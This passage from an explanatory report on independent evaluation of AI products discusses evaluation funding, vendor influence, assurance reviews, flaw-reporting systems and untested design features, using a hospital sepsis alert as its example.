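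Whether fees are compulsory or voluntary affects how independent the fund can be. Suppose five large vendors each pay $400,000 a year and 35 small ones each pay $20,000. The fund has $2.7 million, enough for 18 evaluations at $150,000 each. The sliding scale keeps small firms in the market, but the five large vendors supply 74 per cent of the money. If fees are voluntary and two of these vendors leave after harsh reports, the fund can afford only 12 evaluations. The risk of losing that money could influence the administrator's choice of evaluators.

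Existing funds provide only partial precedents. American public companies must pay a fee to fund the board that oversees their auditors, but they still choose the auditors. Drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's reviews, which the agency's own staff carry out. Britain's financial regulator comes closer, because it can appoint an outside expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its content decisions, but the board still depends on Meta for more money. The Gujarat experiment tested assignment by an outsider, but it used random selection and flat fees instead of competitive bids.

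Companies could also gain influence over a compulsory fund by supplying its staff or shaping its standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a company might use an easily obtained certificate as a defence in court. Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent company influence by giving different bodies the jobs of setting rules, approving evaluators, assigning them and settling disputes. That makes it harder for one company to influence every stage, but it requires more experts, who are already scarce.

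Kalkar and colleagues propose training and certifying more evaluators, and hiding test cases in their routine work to check whether they do it properly. An evaluation of a sepsis alert is easier to staff than one of a leading AI laboratory, because many medical schools could provide a statistician, a few doctors and someone who understands hospital records.

Liability insurance is an alternative to both plans. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that if the law required AI developers to carry it, insurers would assess the risks carefully because their own money would be at stake. This should work best for harm that leads to large claims. It would do less for a patient whose sepsis the alert missed, because the family may never learn that an alert system was in use.

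### Assurance reviews and reports from users

A trial cannot show whether the hospital needed the product. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a review designed at Carnegie Mellon University that starts with that question and continues through design, testing and monitoring. The reviewer interviews everyone from managers to the people affected, collects data and documents, and rates the process and its results on a four-level scale. The reviewer then gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is for inadequate access, so a company cannot earn a better grade by withholding evidence.

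The team tried the review on two systems. One labelled business documents at a large company, and the other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. An employee on the first project said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for", and the tool never went into use. A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. An early review could have identified both problems with little effort.

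These trials show that the interviews can uncover problems, but did not test the rest of the method. Kim and colleagues did not collect either system's data, performance results or documentation, or interview anyone seeking housing. Six experts judged the framework after a ten-minute presentation and mostly liked it. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such a review. The accounting firm PwC, which could sell this kind of service, sponsored the centre that helped fund the work.

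People who use a product every day will also notice faults that no evaluator planned to look for. A nurse might realise that the sepsis alert never fires for patients transferred from another hospital. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) says that people who find flaws in AI systems usually tell nobody, email one company or post on social media. By contrast, many companies offer researchers who find ordinary security holes a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing. Some also pay rewards, and Google paid $12 million in a single year. In April 2025, few of these protections and rewards covered other AI flaws, such as harmful advice.

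Reporting a problem can be difficult. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports and eight shared reports with other organisations. Some required four pieces of information and others about 20. FLARE-AI, the system they built, requires six and can send one report to several developers and incident databases. Security researchers tried it by reporting real flaws they had already found, but the trial did not test whether companies would fix the flaws sooner.

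The hospital can set up its own version by letting staff report faults anonymously to the safety committee, with a copy to the evaluator. A report like the nurse's should prompt a search of the stored scores, which would show within a day how many transferred patients the alert had missed.

### Which parts have evidence behind them

| Design feature | What people have tried | What remains untested |
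|---|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the evaluator, with fixed pay and repeat checks | A randomised experiment with pollution auditors | The same rules for AI evaluators |
| Silent run | Several hospitals have used one | Whether it leads hospitals to make better purchases |
| Staged rollout in random order | A trial on 45 wards with a simple sepsis score | How well it works for products that change every few months |
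| Compulsory pooled fund | Fees for financial oversight and drug reviews | A fund that assigns AI evaluators |
| Binding arbitration over access | EU rules on platform data are a partial model | Any use in AI evaluation |
| Assurance review | Interviews about two systems | Whether products improve afterwards |
| One flaw report for many recipients | Researchers' trials of a prototype | Whether companies fix flaws sooner |
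| Safe harbour for researchers | Common for security flaws | Its effect on reports of other AI flaws |

Kalkar and colleagues' plan would need bodies to accredit evaluators, validate their methods and run the fund. Most of these bodies do not exist or have no authority to do this work. A hospital can use a silent run, a staged rollout and a good contract without waiting for them.

Nobody has tested the whole sequence against ordinary purchasing. A health authority with 20 hospitals about to buy similar sepsis alerts could run this test by randomly choosing 10 to receive an adviser, a model contract and an assigned evaluator. Two years later, it could compare how quickly sepsis patients in the two groups got antibiotics, how many false alarms nurses handled, and how many hospitals had switched off an alert that did not work.
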